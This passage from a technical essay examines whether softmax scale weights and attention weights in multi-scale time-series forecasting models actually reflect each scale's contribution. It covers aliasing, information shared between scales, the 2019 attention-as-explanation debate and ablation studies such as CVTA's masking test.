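The error barely depended on how much weight the removed branches had. Removing branches with a third of the weight gave the same error as removing branches with almost two thirds, and that error was slightly below the full model's. Removing everything the scale weights cover raised the error by about 1%. Each version was run only once, so differences this small may be noise.

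Leaving out only the full-resolution branch would be the most direct check on Cherif's reading, but no version does this. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the linear path could replace much of the lost detail. The ablations also measure error after retraining, whereas a contribution is specific to one forecast of one trained model. To find the contributions we would need the branch outputs, and the paper gives only weights and errors.

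The weights don't track how useful the branches are across datasets either. At this horizon, the full model did slightly better than a plain linear model on ETTh1 (0.417 against 0.422) and worse on ETTh2 (0.173 against 0.166). Its scale weights were identical on both datasets to two decimals.

### Weights inside a correction

In MSMIXER the scale weights cover about half of the final blend, but they can cover much less in other models. *WxFM-XL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pretrained forecaster that predicts each weather station separately, and leaves its parameters unchanged. It splits the forecast into slow, medium and fast components, and trains a smaller network to correct each one using information from other stations.

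For each component, the smaller network cuts the pretrained model's forecast into patches of 6, 12 and 24 hours and computes a correction from each patch size. It combines the three corrections with softmax weights, which it recomputes for every input. The model then multiplies the result by a learned factor β, which, unlike the weights, can be any real number, and adds it to the original component.

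Suppose the pretrained forecast for one component is 20.0 °C, and the three corrections are 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5 degrees, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Their weighted sum is 1.55 degrees, so if β is 0.2, the model adds 0.31 degrees to the forecast. The 24-hour patches, which have 70% of the weight, contribute 0.21 degrees of that. With the same weight, they would have no effect on the forecast if β were zero, and would lower it if β were negative.

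Wang and colleagues don't report the learned weights or the values of β, so we can't tell how large the corrections are, but the errors suggest that their importance varies a good deal. With Timer as the pretrained model and a horizon of 24 hours, the full system reduced the mean squared error for temperature in the Chinese province of Hunan from 5.28 to 5.14. For one component of the wind in north-western France, the error fell from 6.26 to 4.60, although the scale weights sum to one in both cases.

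The multi-scale module is useful in this system. Without it, the French wind error rose from 4.60 to 5.55, and the Hunan temperature error rose to 5.67, which is worse than the pretrained model on its own. But this test removes the whole module, so it can't show whether the patch size with the largest weight contributed the most. The "scales" here are also lengths of forecast segments, so a high weight on the 24-hour patches doesn't directly show the resolution at which the pretrained model used the past.

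### What happened with attention weights

Researchers who study language models met the problem of unequal vector sizes earlier. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that studies of attention weights had ignored the vectors the weights multiply. They proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted vector instead, written ‖α f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the transformed vector for one piece of text.

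Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an early language model, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Previous work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the marks that separate passages, and that changing those weights had little effect on its predictions. In the Wikipedia passages, the vectors for these marks were short, particularly where the weights were large, so the large weights were mostly multiplying short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

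The team also used a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word corresponded to each English word. In the best layer, the error rate against reference alignments was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using norms. The lower error rate makes norms more plausible, since the reference alignments show which words correspond, not which ones the network relied on.

The same team's *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) revised the earlier correction by adding the path that carries each vector past the attention unit unchanged, much as MSMIXER's linear path bypasses its scale branches. The results differed from those of methods that analysed only some of these parts. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) argued that a norm ignores a vector's direction, and instead measured how close each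 vector lies to the output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine size and direction in one formula. With v for the vector and o for the output of the layer, the contribution is

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

The cosine is 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way. These contributions can be positive or negative, and they sum to one. When the output is a single number, the formula reduces to the weight times the readout divided by the forecast. This is the share in the first table of this section, so it has the same problem when the terms nearly cancel.

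In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Leaving out the first token of each text, which absorbs a lot of attention, raised the figure to 45%, and including direction raised it to 83%. The researchers also deleted the vectors that each measure ranked highest. With attention-absorbing tokens excluded, deleting the vectors with the highest contribution weights damaged predictions most, and deleting those with the highest raw attention damaged them least.

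Large weights on small vectors are common in newer language models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in five open-weight models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, in which a few image regions attract much of the attention regardless of the question. In four models, diverting that attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. But in the Gemma-4 family, the vectors for these regions were of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers, so a large weight did mean a large contribution.

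Scale weights could behave either way. They must sum to one even when no scale adds useful information, and a model can satisfy that constraint by putting weight on a scale whose readout is close to zero. None of the forecasting papers discussed here checks for this.

### When the weights are a fair approximation

Weights can serve as rough contributions if the readouts are similar in size and have the same sign. This is plausible for a forecaster whose branches all predict the same future value. In M2Patch's plotted examples, the coarse scale follows the trend and the fine scale adds rapid changes, so each looks like a forecast by itself. Even in BERT, vector lengths typically stayed between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average.

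The further apart two weights are, the more the readouts can differ without changing which scale contributes more. If the readouts have the same sign, the scale with the larger weight contributes more unless the other scale's readout is larger by a factor greater than the ratio of the weights. MSMIXER's average weights of 0.37 and 0.31 have a ratio of 1.19, so a readout 20% larger on the coarsest branch would reverse the order of their contributions. Weights of 0.55 and 0.12 have a ratio of 4.6, so the readouts could differ much more without reversing the order. With a spread like BERT's, one readout could be about 1.6 times another, which is enough to overturn any ranking of MSMIXER's branches.

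If a model has a linear output or produces a finished forecast for each scale, an analyst can easily check whether large weights mean large contributions. The analyst runs the trained model on data it hasn't seen, records each scale's readout relative to the window mean, and counts how often the scale with the largest weight also has the largest contribution. Separate counts for near and distant steps, and for windows with and without gaps, are useful because M2Patch's contributions changed along the horizon while its weights did not. If the output network is nonlinear, the analyst can make a similar comparison using the lengths and directions of the weighted vectors, but only for contributions to the sum that enters the network.

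The weights match the shares if and only if every scale's readout equals the combined forecast, but in that case the weights make no difference to the forecast. If the readouts are nearly equal, such as 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, the model will predict something between 3.0 and 3.2 whichever scale has the largest weight.

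## Whether a scale's weight refers only to that scale's information

Even an exactly calculated contribution belongs only to one part of the network. Treating the coarse branch's contribution as the contribution of slow changes assumes that this branch holds only slow changes and the fine branch only fast ones. Most multi-scale forecasters don't guarantee this.

### Nested information in a recurrent stack

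Suppose HD-TTS receives 72 hourly values, and each of its four recurrent layers passes on every third vector, counting back from the latest. The first layer computes its last vector after processing all 72 values. That vector is the "fine" representation, but it could store the average of the past three days just as well as a jump in the last hour.

The second layer receives the vectors for hours 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 72, each of which can already summarise everything before it. The third layer receives the vectors for hours 9, 18 and so on up to 72, and the fourth receives those for hours 18, 45 and 72. All three layers receive the vector for hour 72, so a spike in the latest reading can directly affect the slowest representation.

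The layers differ in how easily old readings survive, since every memory update can overwrite something. In the first layer, a reading from hour 1 has to survive 71 further updates to affect the last vector. By moving up through the stack, it can reach the last vector of the fourth layer in as few as seven. The coarse layers therefore make it easier to keep old information, but they don't exclude recent information. Marisca and colleagues say that downsampling helps the model isolate specific dynamics and capture slower ones. When they interpret their plots, they treat the coarse representations as "associated with slower dynamics", but the design supports this only as a tendency.

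Some of what the representations contain doesn't come from the readings. The input encoder merges each reading with the mask, the clock features and the sensor's learned vector before the model forms any scales. The clock features encode the time of day and the day of the year as sine waves. The model could learn from these and the sensor's vector that a roadside sensor usually peaks at eight in the morning, and store this daily profile in the coarse representation. A large weight on that representation would then multiply a daily pattern that doesn't depend on recent readings.

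### A daily cycle disguised as a slower one

Averaging the raw readings seems to separate scales more cleanly, because each coarse branch then has its own input. Cherif argues that 16-step averages in MSMIXER keep only weekly and slower patterns. We can check this with a daily cycle in hourly data.

A daily cycle advances by 15° per hour. To average N consecutive values of a cosine, multiply their sum by 2 sin 7.5°. All the terms except the first and last then cancel, and the average turns out to be the cosine at the middle of the block times

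sin(N × 7.5°) / (N × sin 7.5°)

For N = 4 this factor is 0.5 / (4 × 0.1305) = 0.96, and for N = 16 it is 0.866 / (16 × 0.1305) = 0.41. Averaging over 16 hours therefore leaves 41% of the daily cycle's amplitude.

The remaining cycle also changes its apparent period. It advances by 16 × 15° = 240° from one 16-hour block to the next, which is the same as moving back 120°, so the averages repeat every three blocks, or 48 hours.

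| Block length | Amplitude kept | Averages per day | Apparent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 24 | 24 hours |
| 4 hours | 96% | 6 | 24 hours |
| 16 hours | 41% | 1.5 | 48 hours |
| 24 hours | 0% | 1 | none |

For example, if particle readings swing by 10 units around their mean and one block is centred on a peak, the 16-hour averages are 4.1, −2.1, −2.1, 4.1 and so on. A real 48-hour cycle with an amplitude of 5 would produce the same averages, so the coarse branch can't distinguish the two, however well it is trained.

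This effect is called *aliasing*. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) describes it as a side effect of downsampling that makes fast components indistinguishable from slow ones. According to *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), it occurs when the sampling rate is less than twice the signal's bandwidth. A daily cycle therefore needs more than two values per day, and 16-hour blocks provide only 1.5. The running example avoids the problem for the daily cycle because its blocks last exactly one day and one week.

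The content of a branch also depends on how often the sensors take readings. Two of Cherif's four datasets have a reading every 15 minutes, so 16 steps cover four hours and the coarsest branch keeps 96% of the daily cycle, at its true period. The full 336-step window covers only three and a half days, too short for a weekly cycle. The coarsest branch received a weight of 0.28 on one of these datasets and 0.32 on the hourly ones, but these weights refer to quite different information.

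The full-resolution branch has the opposite problem, because its hourly values include all the information in the coarse branches, whose averages can be calculated from them. Cherif acknowledges that this branch covers all frequencies, down to the slowest drift. Its weight of 0.36 to 0.39 is therefore no evidence that fine-grained patterns matter most, since the branch could be forecasting mainly from the trend.

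HD-TTS skips vectors instead of averaging readings, and has no fixed filter to smooth them first. Its recurrent layers could learn to do the smoothing, but they may not. Ribeiro and Schön found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could in principle have learned the necessary filters.

### What the scales have in common

If several scales hold the same information, the weights have no control over that part. Suppose each scale's representation is the sum of a shared part c and a part d of its own. Because the weights sum to one,

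w₁(c + d₁) + w₂(c + d₂) + w₃(c + d₃) = c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

The forecast includes all of the shared part whatever the weights are. For example, suppose the shared readout is 10 and the scales' own parts are 1, 0 and −1, from fine to coarse. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give a forecast of 9.7. The coarse scale contributes 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, or 46%, but either of the other scales could have supplied nearly all of that information.

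Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this equation in *DisMS-TS* to argue that weighted fusion can give shared features too much or too little influence. They averaged recordings of human activity into four coarser versions, then passed these and the originals through a recurrent network. The resulting representations were highly correlated across all five scales. This was a classification task, and correlation doesn't prove that representations split neatly into a sum, but the same overlap is likely in forecasters that average their inputs this way.

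Their remedy is to split each representation into a shared part and a scale-specific part, and to add two penalties during training. One pushes the shared parts to point in the same direction, and the other pushes the scale-specific parts to be at right angles to one another. After training, the scale-specific parts were nearly uncorrelated, so they differ from one another, but a "coarse-specific" part could still encode fast-changing information.

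Long patches don't necessarily hold only slow content either, because a patch keeps all its values. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines a version of the pretrained forecaster Chronos-Bolt with 16-step patches. The model stored both slow and fast components in each vector, in separate parts. Its attention scores mainly followed the slow component, which spoiled the fast patterns.

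### Stricter separation

A filter bank splits a signal into frequency bands from which the original can be reconstructed. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, replaces two neighbouring values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. For 40 and 44, these are 59.4 and −2.8, and adding them and dividing by √2 gives back 40. Repeating the split on the sums produces bands of progressively lower frequency. If each branch received one band, the branch's weight would multiply a forecast made from that band alone. The separation would still be imperfect, since half the difference between neighbouring hourly values contains 13% of the amplitude of a daily cycle.

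*DPWMixer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a wavelet pyramid to cure the aliasing caused by average pooling. But its published algorithm passes only the sums to the coarser branches, and no branch receives the differences. Each sum is the average multiplied by √2, so the aliasing remains. Three rounds of halving reduce hourly data to one value every eight hours. At that spacing, a 12-hour cycle, such as two rush hours a day, keeps 42% of its amplitude and looks like a 24-hour cycle.

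Replacing the wavelets with average pooling raised the mean squared error on electricity data by about 12%. Li and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, but that explanation doesn't fit the algorithm as written. The difference may come from the changed scale of the inputs, or from a detail of the code that the algorithm omits. The finest branch receives the whole series, so its weight doesn't refer to a frequency band, although Li and colleagues describe the softmax weights as letting the model focus on the best band for each variable.

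Explicit decomposition, as in MSMIXER's linear path, is a simpler way to separate fast changes from slow ones. The trend in that path is a moving average over 25 steps. This average keeps only 4% of a daily cycle's amplitude in hourly data but 89% in 15-minute data, where most of the daily cycle therefore counts as trend.

Weights that sum to one also suit strictly separated bands poorly. The bands add up to the signal, so their forecasts should be added without scaling any of them down. If softmax gives the slow band a weight of 0.5, its branch has to predict twice the band's value to compensate. The weight would then refer to a single band but be a poor measure of its importance.

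*N-HiTS* (2022) avoids this problem by adding up its components without weights. It also restricts what each block can produce. A coarse block outputs only a few values, and the model interpolates between them to cover the horizon. A block that outputs four values for 24 hours, for example, can't produce a one-hour spike. Each block also subtracts the part of the history it has accounted for and passes the rest to the next block.

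In N-HiTS, the coarse block's output is therefore slow, but its input can still include fast changes. The model downsamples by keeping the largest value in each group. With groups of three, the readings 40, 44, 90, 42, 38 and 40 become 90 and 42, so the spike reaches the coarse block at full height and can shift the slow component. A weight on such a block would refer to the shape of what the block adds to the forecast, not to the time scale of the information it used.

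### Deliberate exchange between scales

Other designers mix scales on purpose because they expect it to improve accuracy. In *HMformer*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues downsample the output of each branch and add it to the input of the next coarser branch. The coarsest branch therefore contains processed information from all the finer ones, much as in the recurrent stack.

The model in *Sparse-Scale Transformer with Bidirectional Awareness for Time Series Forecasting*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, passes information between scales in both directions. Coarse scales help determine which parts of the history the fine scales attend to, and fine scales supply coarse ones with details lost in downsampling. If a model like this also had scale weights, a large weight on the coarse branch would show only where the information was just before the final sum, and that information could have entered the model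 at any scale.

Information from different scales can mix even when each scale has its own module. *MSAR* (2026) gives every scale its own forecasting module but passes the coarse predictions to the finer modules, which refine them. The finest forecast therefore depends on every coarser module, and it would be a mistake to credit it to fine detail alone.

Exchange between scales isn't essential for accuracy. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) uses a learned downsampling operator with no further interaction between scales, and its model had the lowest error in 13 of 16 comparisons. But the paper leaves out this interaction on the grounds that the operator already preserves structure across scales, so we can't assume that the model's scales are independent either.

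### Whether training makes branches specialise

Someone who reads scale weights as an explanation could reply that what a branch learns to use matters more than what it might contain. The architecture may make specialisation the easiest solution without enforcing it. In MSMIXER, the first layer of the coarsest branch has 1,344 weights, compared with 21,504 in the full-resolution branch. Training might well result in the smaller branch modelling slow changes, since it has less room to fit noise. In a recurrent stack, the shorter route for old readings could have a similar effect.

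This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. In the example plotted in *N-HiTS*, the components separated clearly by time scale when the model used downsampling and interpolation. The paper describes the components without these constraints as "not interpretable". This suggests that the constraints produced much of the separation, although the comparison is visual and covers only one dataset. Cherif concedes that the softmax gate in MSMIXER "does not strongly specialise the branches". However, near-equal weights don't rule out specialisation, because three fully specialised branches could each receive a third of the weight.

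To probe the scales directly, an analyst could take a few hundred windows the trained model hasn't seen and add a small sine wave with a known period to the readings, leaving the mask and clock features unchanged. The analyst would then measure how far each scale's representation moves, relative to how much it normally varies between windows. Repeating this with periods from a few hours to a week, and with several starting points for each wave, would give a response curve for every scale.

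If the branches have specialised, the fine scale responds mainly to short periods and the coarse scale mainly to long ones. If the curves largely overlap, the labels are misleading. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the separation comes from the architecture alone. Shifting the clock features by a few hours, but not the readings, would show whether a "coarse" representation also encodes the time of day.

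The closest published experiment is by Ribeiro and Schön, who tested whether convolutional networks could distinguish oscillations in their input. They found that redundancy among the intermediate channels was important to the networks' success. A probe of scale weights would need to examine each scale separately, because the whole model can distinguish two cycles even if one of its branches can't. In MSMIXER with hourly data, for instance, the coarsest branch would respond to a daily wave exactly as it would to a 48-hour wave about half the size, while the full-resolution branch could tell them apart.

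## Whether other weights would give the same forecast

When several time scales hold overlapping information, a forecasting model may be able to divide its attention weight among them in many ways and still predict the same value. If so, the weights it uses explain little about the forecast. This is a practical concern because overlap is common in multi-scale models. Researchers debated much the same question about text classifiers in 2019.

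### Why similar scales leave the weights open

Suppose a model has two scales with representations z₁ and z₂ and weights w and 1 − w. We can rewrite the weighted sum as

w z₁ + (1 − w) z₂ = z₂ + w (z₁ − z₂)

If the two vectors are equal, the last term vanishes and every w gives the same sum. The forecast is then the same too, even with a nonlinear output network like the one in HD-TTS, because the network receives the same vector each time. If the vectors are nearly equal, shifting weight from one to the other changes the sum by the amount of weight shifted times the small difference between them.

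A scale's readout is what the model would predict from that scale alone. In models that have a linear output or make a complete forecast for each scale, moving an amount m of weight between scales changes the forecast by at most m times the gap between the smallest and largest readouts. The table applies four sets of weights to two invented cases.

| Weights (hourly, daily, weekly) | Forecast with readouts 12.0, 12.2, 12.4 | Forecast with readouts 4, 9, 16 |
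|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.12, 0.55 | 12.24 | 11.20 |
| 0.55, 0.12, 0.33 | 12.16 | 8.56 |
| One third each | 12.20 | 9.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 12.00 | 4.00 |

Swapping the hourly and weekly weights reverses the explanation a reader would give. The swap changes the forecast by 0.09 in the first case and by 2.64 in the second.

Training has the same trouble telling the options apart. It adjusts each raw score according to how strongly the forecast ŷ responds to it, and for a softmax that response is

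∂ŷ/∂e(s) = w(s) × (r(s) − ŷ)

where r(s) is the readout of scale s. With the weights in the first row, the response for the weekly scale is 0.09 in the first case and 2.64 in the second, about thirty times as strong. If the readouts nearly agree on most training windows, the scores barely move from their starting values, or they drift with the order of the training examples. This could be why the three weights in MSMIXER, which start at one third, ended so close to it. The scales may still disagree on a few unusual windows, and there the weights matter a good deal.

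If a model's scale weights are fixed and each branch ends in a linear layer, as in M2Patch, different weights can give exactly the same forecasts. Suppose the fine and coarse branches have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, halving the output of the fine branch's last layer and tripling the output of the coarse branch's last layer would leave the forecast unchanged for every possible input, but the weights would now favour the fine scale by four to one. A user could not tell from the model's behaviour which version they had. When a model recomputes its weights for each window, this rescaling no longer works exactly, because the softmax denominator changes from window to window.

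### The dispute over attention in text classifiers

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute gave each word of a text a vector and a softmax weight, then made a prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and presented the heatmap as an explanation of the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, including the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) and leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is deleted). To test whether different weights would change the prediction, they randomly shuffled the attention weights of trained models, then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small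 tolerance. They argued that if quite different weights give the same prediction, it is hard to maintain that the original weights explain it.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) sums up the answer to both questions as "No, largely they do not." The weights didn't correlate consistently with the other measures, and many alternative weights led to similar outputs.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased weights instead of replacing them. They set the largest weight to zero and checked whether the classifier changed its decision, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If larger weights mark more important inputs, erasing the largest should change the decision much more often than erasing a random one. Their results were "tentatively positive", but erasing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. That surprised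 them because these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences, so each weight covered a substantial part of the text. A forecaster also has close to ten scales.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, and had treated each weight as a free number rather than as something the model's parameters compute. A real classifier has to produce the weights for all texts with one set of parameters, and there may be no set that produces the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore wanted alternatives to come from a model trained to use them. They also proposed simpler comparisons, such as giving all words equal weight and measuring the variation between training runs from different random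 starting points.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the adversarial weights in this stricter way, the weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. A second set of weights shows that the first is not the only explanation, but the first may still be one.

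Two models could forecast the same smog episode, one from the weekly means and the other from the hourly values, and each set of weights could describe its own model correctly. Finding other weights that give the same forecast therefore doesn't prove that attention weights can never explain anything. But this argument doesn't support a statement like "the forecast is high because the model put its weight on the weekly scale", which implies that the same trained model would have predicted something else if its weight had been elsewhere. Changing the weights in that model tests this directly, whether or not training could have produced the new weights.

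### From words to scales

How far the objection about detached weights applies depends on how a forecaster gets its scores. In MSMIXER the scores are free parameters, so training could in principle produce any positive weights that add up to one, and the objection does not apply. HD-TTS computes its scores by comparing each representation with one learned vector θ of 64 numbers. For one sensor in one window, there is usually a θ that would produce any desired scores for all 16 representations. But HD-TTS uses the same θ for every sensor and window, so it may well be unable to produce a set of alternative weights chosen window by window.

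With only three scales, an analyst can try all five other orderings of the weights instead of sampling at random. But a correlation between the weights and another measure of importance means little for a single window, because two unrelated rankings of three scales agree completely one time in six. The analyst would have to pool many windows for that comparison.

Forecasts are also easier to test than class labels. A classifier can keep its decision while its confidence falls from 99% to 60%, so an unchanged label may hide a large effect. A forecast is a number in known units, so the analyst can judge whether a change of 0.09 micrograms matters.

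In both settings, the weighted vectors can contain overlapping information. In a recurrent text classifier, the vector for one word can contain information about the words around it, and in HD-TTS, the coarse representations can contain recent readings. Erasing one weight then removes little information. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the general problem in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. If two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect and makes it look unimportant, while removing both has a large effect.

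### Forecasters that do without their attention weights

Several studies have since examined attention in transformers, the type of network behind most attention-based forecasters. They look at attention between *tokens*, the units into which a transformer divides its input, which can be time steps, patches or whole variables. None of them tests weights over scales, but both kinds of weight come from a softmax.

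A transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares queries with keys to get the attention weights, then uses those weights to sum the values. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Attention Matrix Really the Key to Self-Attention*, replaced both steps with element-wise operations in six forecasters. For instance, they multiplied each token's query by its own key, number by number, applied softmax, and multiplied the result by the token's own value. The layer then moves no information between tokens and has no attention weights to read.

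For most models and datasets, this made little difference. In PatchTST, whose tokens are patches, the mean squared error rose by 1.16% on average. In a model based on the older Informer, whose tokens are time steps, it fell by 2.59%. The averages hide some exceptions, though, as these errors (averaged over four horizons) show:

| Model and dataset | With attention | With element-wise product |
|---|---|---|
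| PatchTST, weather | 0.230 | 0.233 |
| iTransformer, ETTh1 (7 variables) | 0.457 | 0.442 |
| iTransformer, road traffic (862 variables) | 0.422 | 0.453 |
| ICTSP, ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.409 |
| ICTSP, ETTm1 | 0.367 | 0.670 |

In iTransformer, each token is a variable, so variables exchange information only through attention. Without attention, the error rose by about 7% on the three datasets with the most variables (traffic, electricity and solar power) and fell or stayed level on the others. A network of hundreds of sensors is more like those three datasets than the others. ICTSP's error on ETTm1 rose sharply at long horizons, from 0.431 to 1.210 at 720 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that attention may act as a stabiliser there.

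Li and colleagues retrained five of the six models after the replacement. Those results show that the task rarely requires attention weights, but not whether the original models relied on theirs. The sixth model, TimePFN, was available only in trained form, and the team swapped the operation without retraining it. The product version then matched or beat the original in 5 of 16 comparisons. Its error rose from 0.941 to 1.404 on solar power and fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.310, on electricity. Li and colleagues count the TimePFN result among their strongest evidence. The swap did strikingly little damage on some datasets, but the solar result suggests that the trained model depended on its attention on that dataset.

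Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, made more gradual changes, which separate two things that attention does. It mixes information from different tokens, and it decides how much of each token goes into the mixture. They compared the learned weights with equal weights for all tokens, with weights that let each token see only itself, and with no attention output at all. These are the mean squared errors for PatchTST and for Timer, a large pretrained forecaster:

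| Attention | PatchTST, ETTh1 | Timer, electricity | Timer, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.350 |
| Equal weights | 0.392 | 0.135 | 0.358 |
| Each token sees only itself | 0.381 | 0.155 | 0.397 |
| None | 0.384 | 0.154 | 0.394 |

PatchTST did slightly better without attention. Liang and colleagues conclude that its transformer blocks degenerate into a plain feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately and leaves the final layer to combine them. Timer is more instructive about scale weights because it does need information from several patches. Its errors rose by 13% to 17% without mixing but by only about 2% with equal weights, so it hardly depends on the proportions a heatmap would show.

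That isn't true of every model in the study. In Lag-Llama, another pretrained forecaster, equal weights raised the error on solar power from 0.381 to 0.489 and lowered it on airline passengers from 0.118 to 0.069. The tables for iTransformer are identical to those for PatchTST, apparently by mistake, so they add no evidence.

Another experiment tests this more directly because it changes the attention weights and leaves the rest of a trained model alone. Liang and colleagues added noise to the attention scores and blended the resulting weights with equal ones, until the original weights had no influence. The forecasts stayed about as accurate, whereas similar disturbances to the feed-forward layers made them much worse. When the team used equal weights in a trained image classifier, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 33.4%, so the method can detect when a model depends on its attention weights.

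The study also includes a case in which the weights were informative. The researchers built a series with a triangular bump every 80 steps, where each bump's height depended on the height of the previous one. A forecaster that had learned this rule should attend to the latest bumps. PatchTST gave patches with bumps about the same weights as patches without them, and it often predicted the wrong height. The similar weights were thus consistent with the model's failure to learn the rule.

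The study also included Pathformer, the forecaster that chooses among patch sizes. Letting each token see only itself left its error on ETTh1 almost unchanged (0.383 against 0.384 for 96 steps) and raised it on ETTm2 from 0.168 to 0.174. This experiment tested the attention inside Pathformer, not the weights its router gives to patch sizes. The equivalent experiment on scale weights would replace them with equal weights in a trained multi-scale model.

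The choice of benchmarks may explain part of these results. Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, find that accuracy on the usual datasets comes mainly from using each variable's own past, and that other variables help little. They attribute this largely to the datasets, which are stationary (their statistical behaviour stays much the same over time) and easy to predict from their own history. If a variable's recent past is nearly enough to predict it, many ways of weighting everything else will give an adequate forecast. We can't assume the same for a sensor that has sent no data for ten hours, because the model doesn't have that sensor's recent past.

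### A test that found the opposite

In one published test, a forecaster did depend heavily on its attention weights. The model in *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) forecasts hospital measurements that arrive at irregular times, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. For each variable, it keeps the latest value, the time since that value arrived and the latest slope. One attention unit combines the variables' latest values and another combines their slopes. The model turns each result into a correction and adds both to the last observed value of the variable it is forecasting.

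To test the weights, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest to zero for each forecast in the trained model and scaled up the rest so that they again summed to one. On Physionet, a dataset with 37 intensive care variables, this raised the mean squared error by 0.0417. Doing the same with the three least attended variables changed the error by about −0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are "indeed faithful to prediction".

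The first effect is a roughly 19-fold increase over the model's normal error on this dataset, which is about 0.0023. The masked model's error is about four times that of the worst of the 13 other models in the paper's comparison. Unlike PatchTST, then, this model would not forecast just as well with almost any weights.

The contrast between the two effects is less informative than it looks, because much of it follows from arithmetic. If the masked variables hold a total weight of m, then masking them changes the weighted sum by

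m × (average vector of the remaining variables − average vector of the masked variables)

where both averages use the original weights. The change is proportional to the weight removed, whatever the variables mean. In an example from another dataset with 96 variables, the three most attended variables hold 0.50 of the weight. From the published figures, the three least attended can hold at most 0.008. Masking the top three therefore removes at least sixty times as much weight. Unless the vectors differ in size or direction in some unusual way, almost any softmax model would show a large effect for the top three and practically none for the bottom three.

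A comparison with three randomly chosen variables, like the random weight in Serrano and Smith's experiment, would have better shown whether the ranking matters. Relating each effect to the amount of weight removed would have been better still. Joshi and Hauskrecht report neither, and they don't try alternative weights such as equal ones.

Masking also gives the later layers sums that did not occur in training. In the 96-variable example, removing half the weight doubles the influence of every remaining variable. Some of the extra error may come from this unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. In the paper, the researchers replaced attention with a feed-forward network trained on the same inputs, and the error on Physionet rose by only 19%, from 0.00226 to 0.00269. So the trained model depends on its attention, but a different model can extract most of the same information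 without it.

The effect also varies greatly between variables that share a single verdict of "faithful". Masking the top three raised the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, by 19%, from 0.064 to 0.076, and the error for oxygen saturation more than a hundredfold, from 0.0015 to 0.1996. The model often gives a large weight to the variable it is forecasting, so part of the increase in error could come from hiding that variable's own latest value. Testing whether the model relies on *other* variables would require masking those separately.

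The confidence interval for the main effect is narrow, from 0.0415 to 0.0420, but it reflects only variation between forecasts by the trained model. The test is evidence about whether the forecast depends on the weighted vectors, but not about whether a second training run would attend to the same variables, or whether training could have produced other weights with equally good forecasts.

### How training choices shape the weights

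If many divisions of weight work about equally well, details of the training procedure can decide which one the model ends up with. The initial weights can matter, for example, because under softmax the forecast responds to a scale's score and readout in proportion to the scale's current weight. A scale that starts with a small weight therefore learns slowly, in both its score and its branch. Its weight can stay small as a result, even if its information would have been useful.

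*Curse of Attention* (2024) analyses a network trained to predict the next step of a series, and derives that uneven learning in its layers unavoidably leaves some important features with low softmax scores. In *SAMformer*, Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a simple linear forecasting problem with a known solution. The models could represent that solution, but training did not reach it, and the team traced the failure to attention. Low weights in such models can result from how training went, so they are not reliable evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

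In models that switch scales off completely, the feedback is stronger. When Pathformer's router drops a patch size, the branch for that size learns nothing from that example. The selected branches improve, which makes the router more likely to select them again. Chen and colleagues, who designed Pathformer, wanted to prevent the router from always choosing the same few patch sizes and neglecting others that might be useful. They therefore add random noise to the scores before the softmax:

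weights = softmax(x W + ε × softplus(x V))

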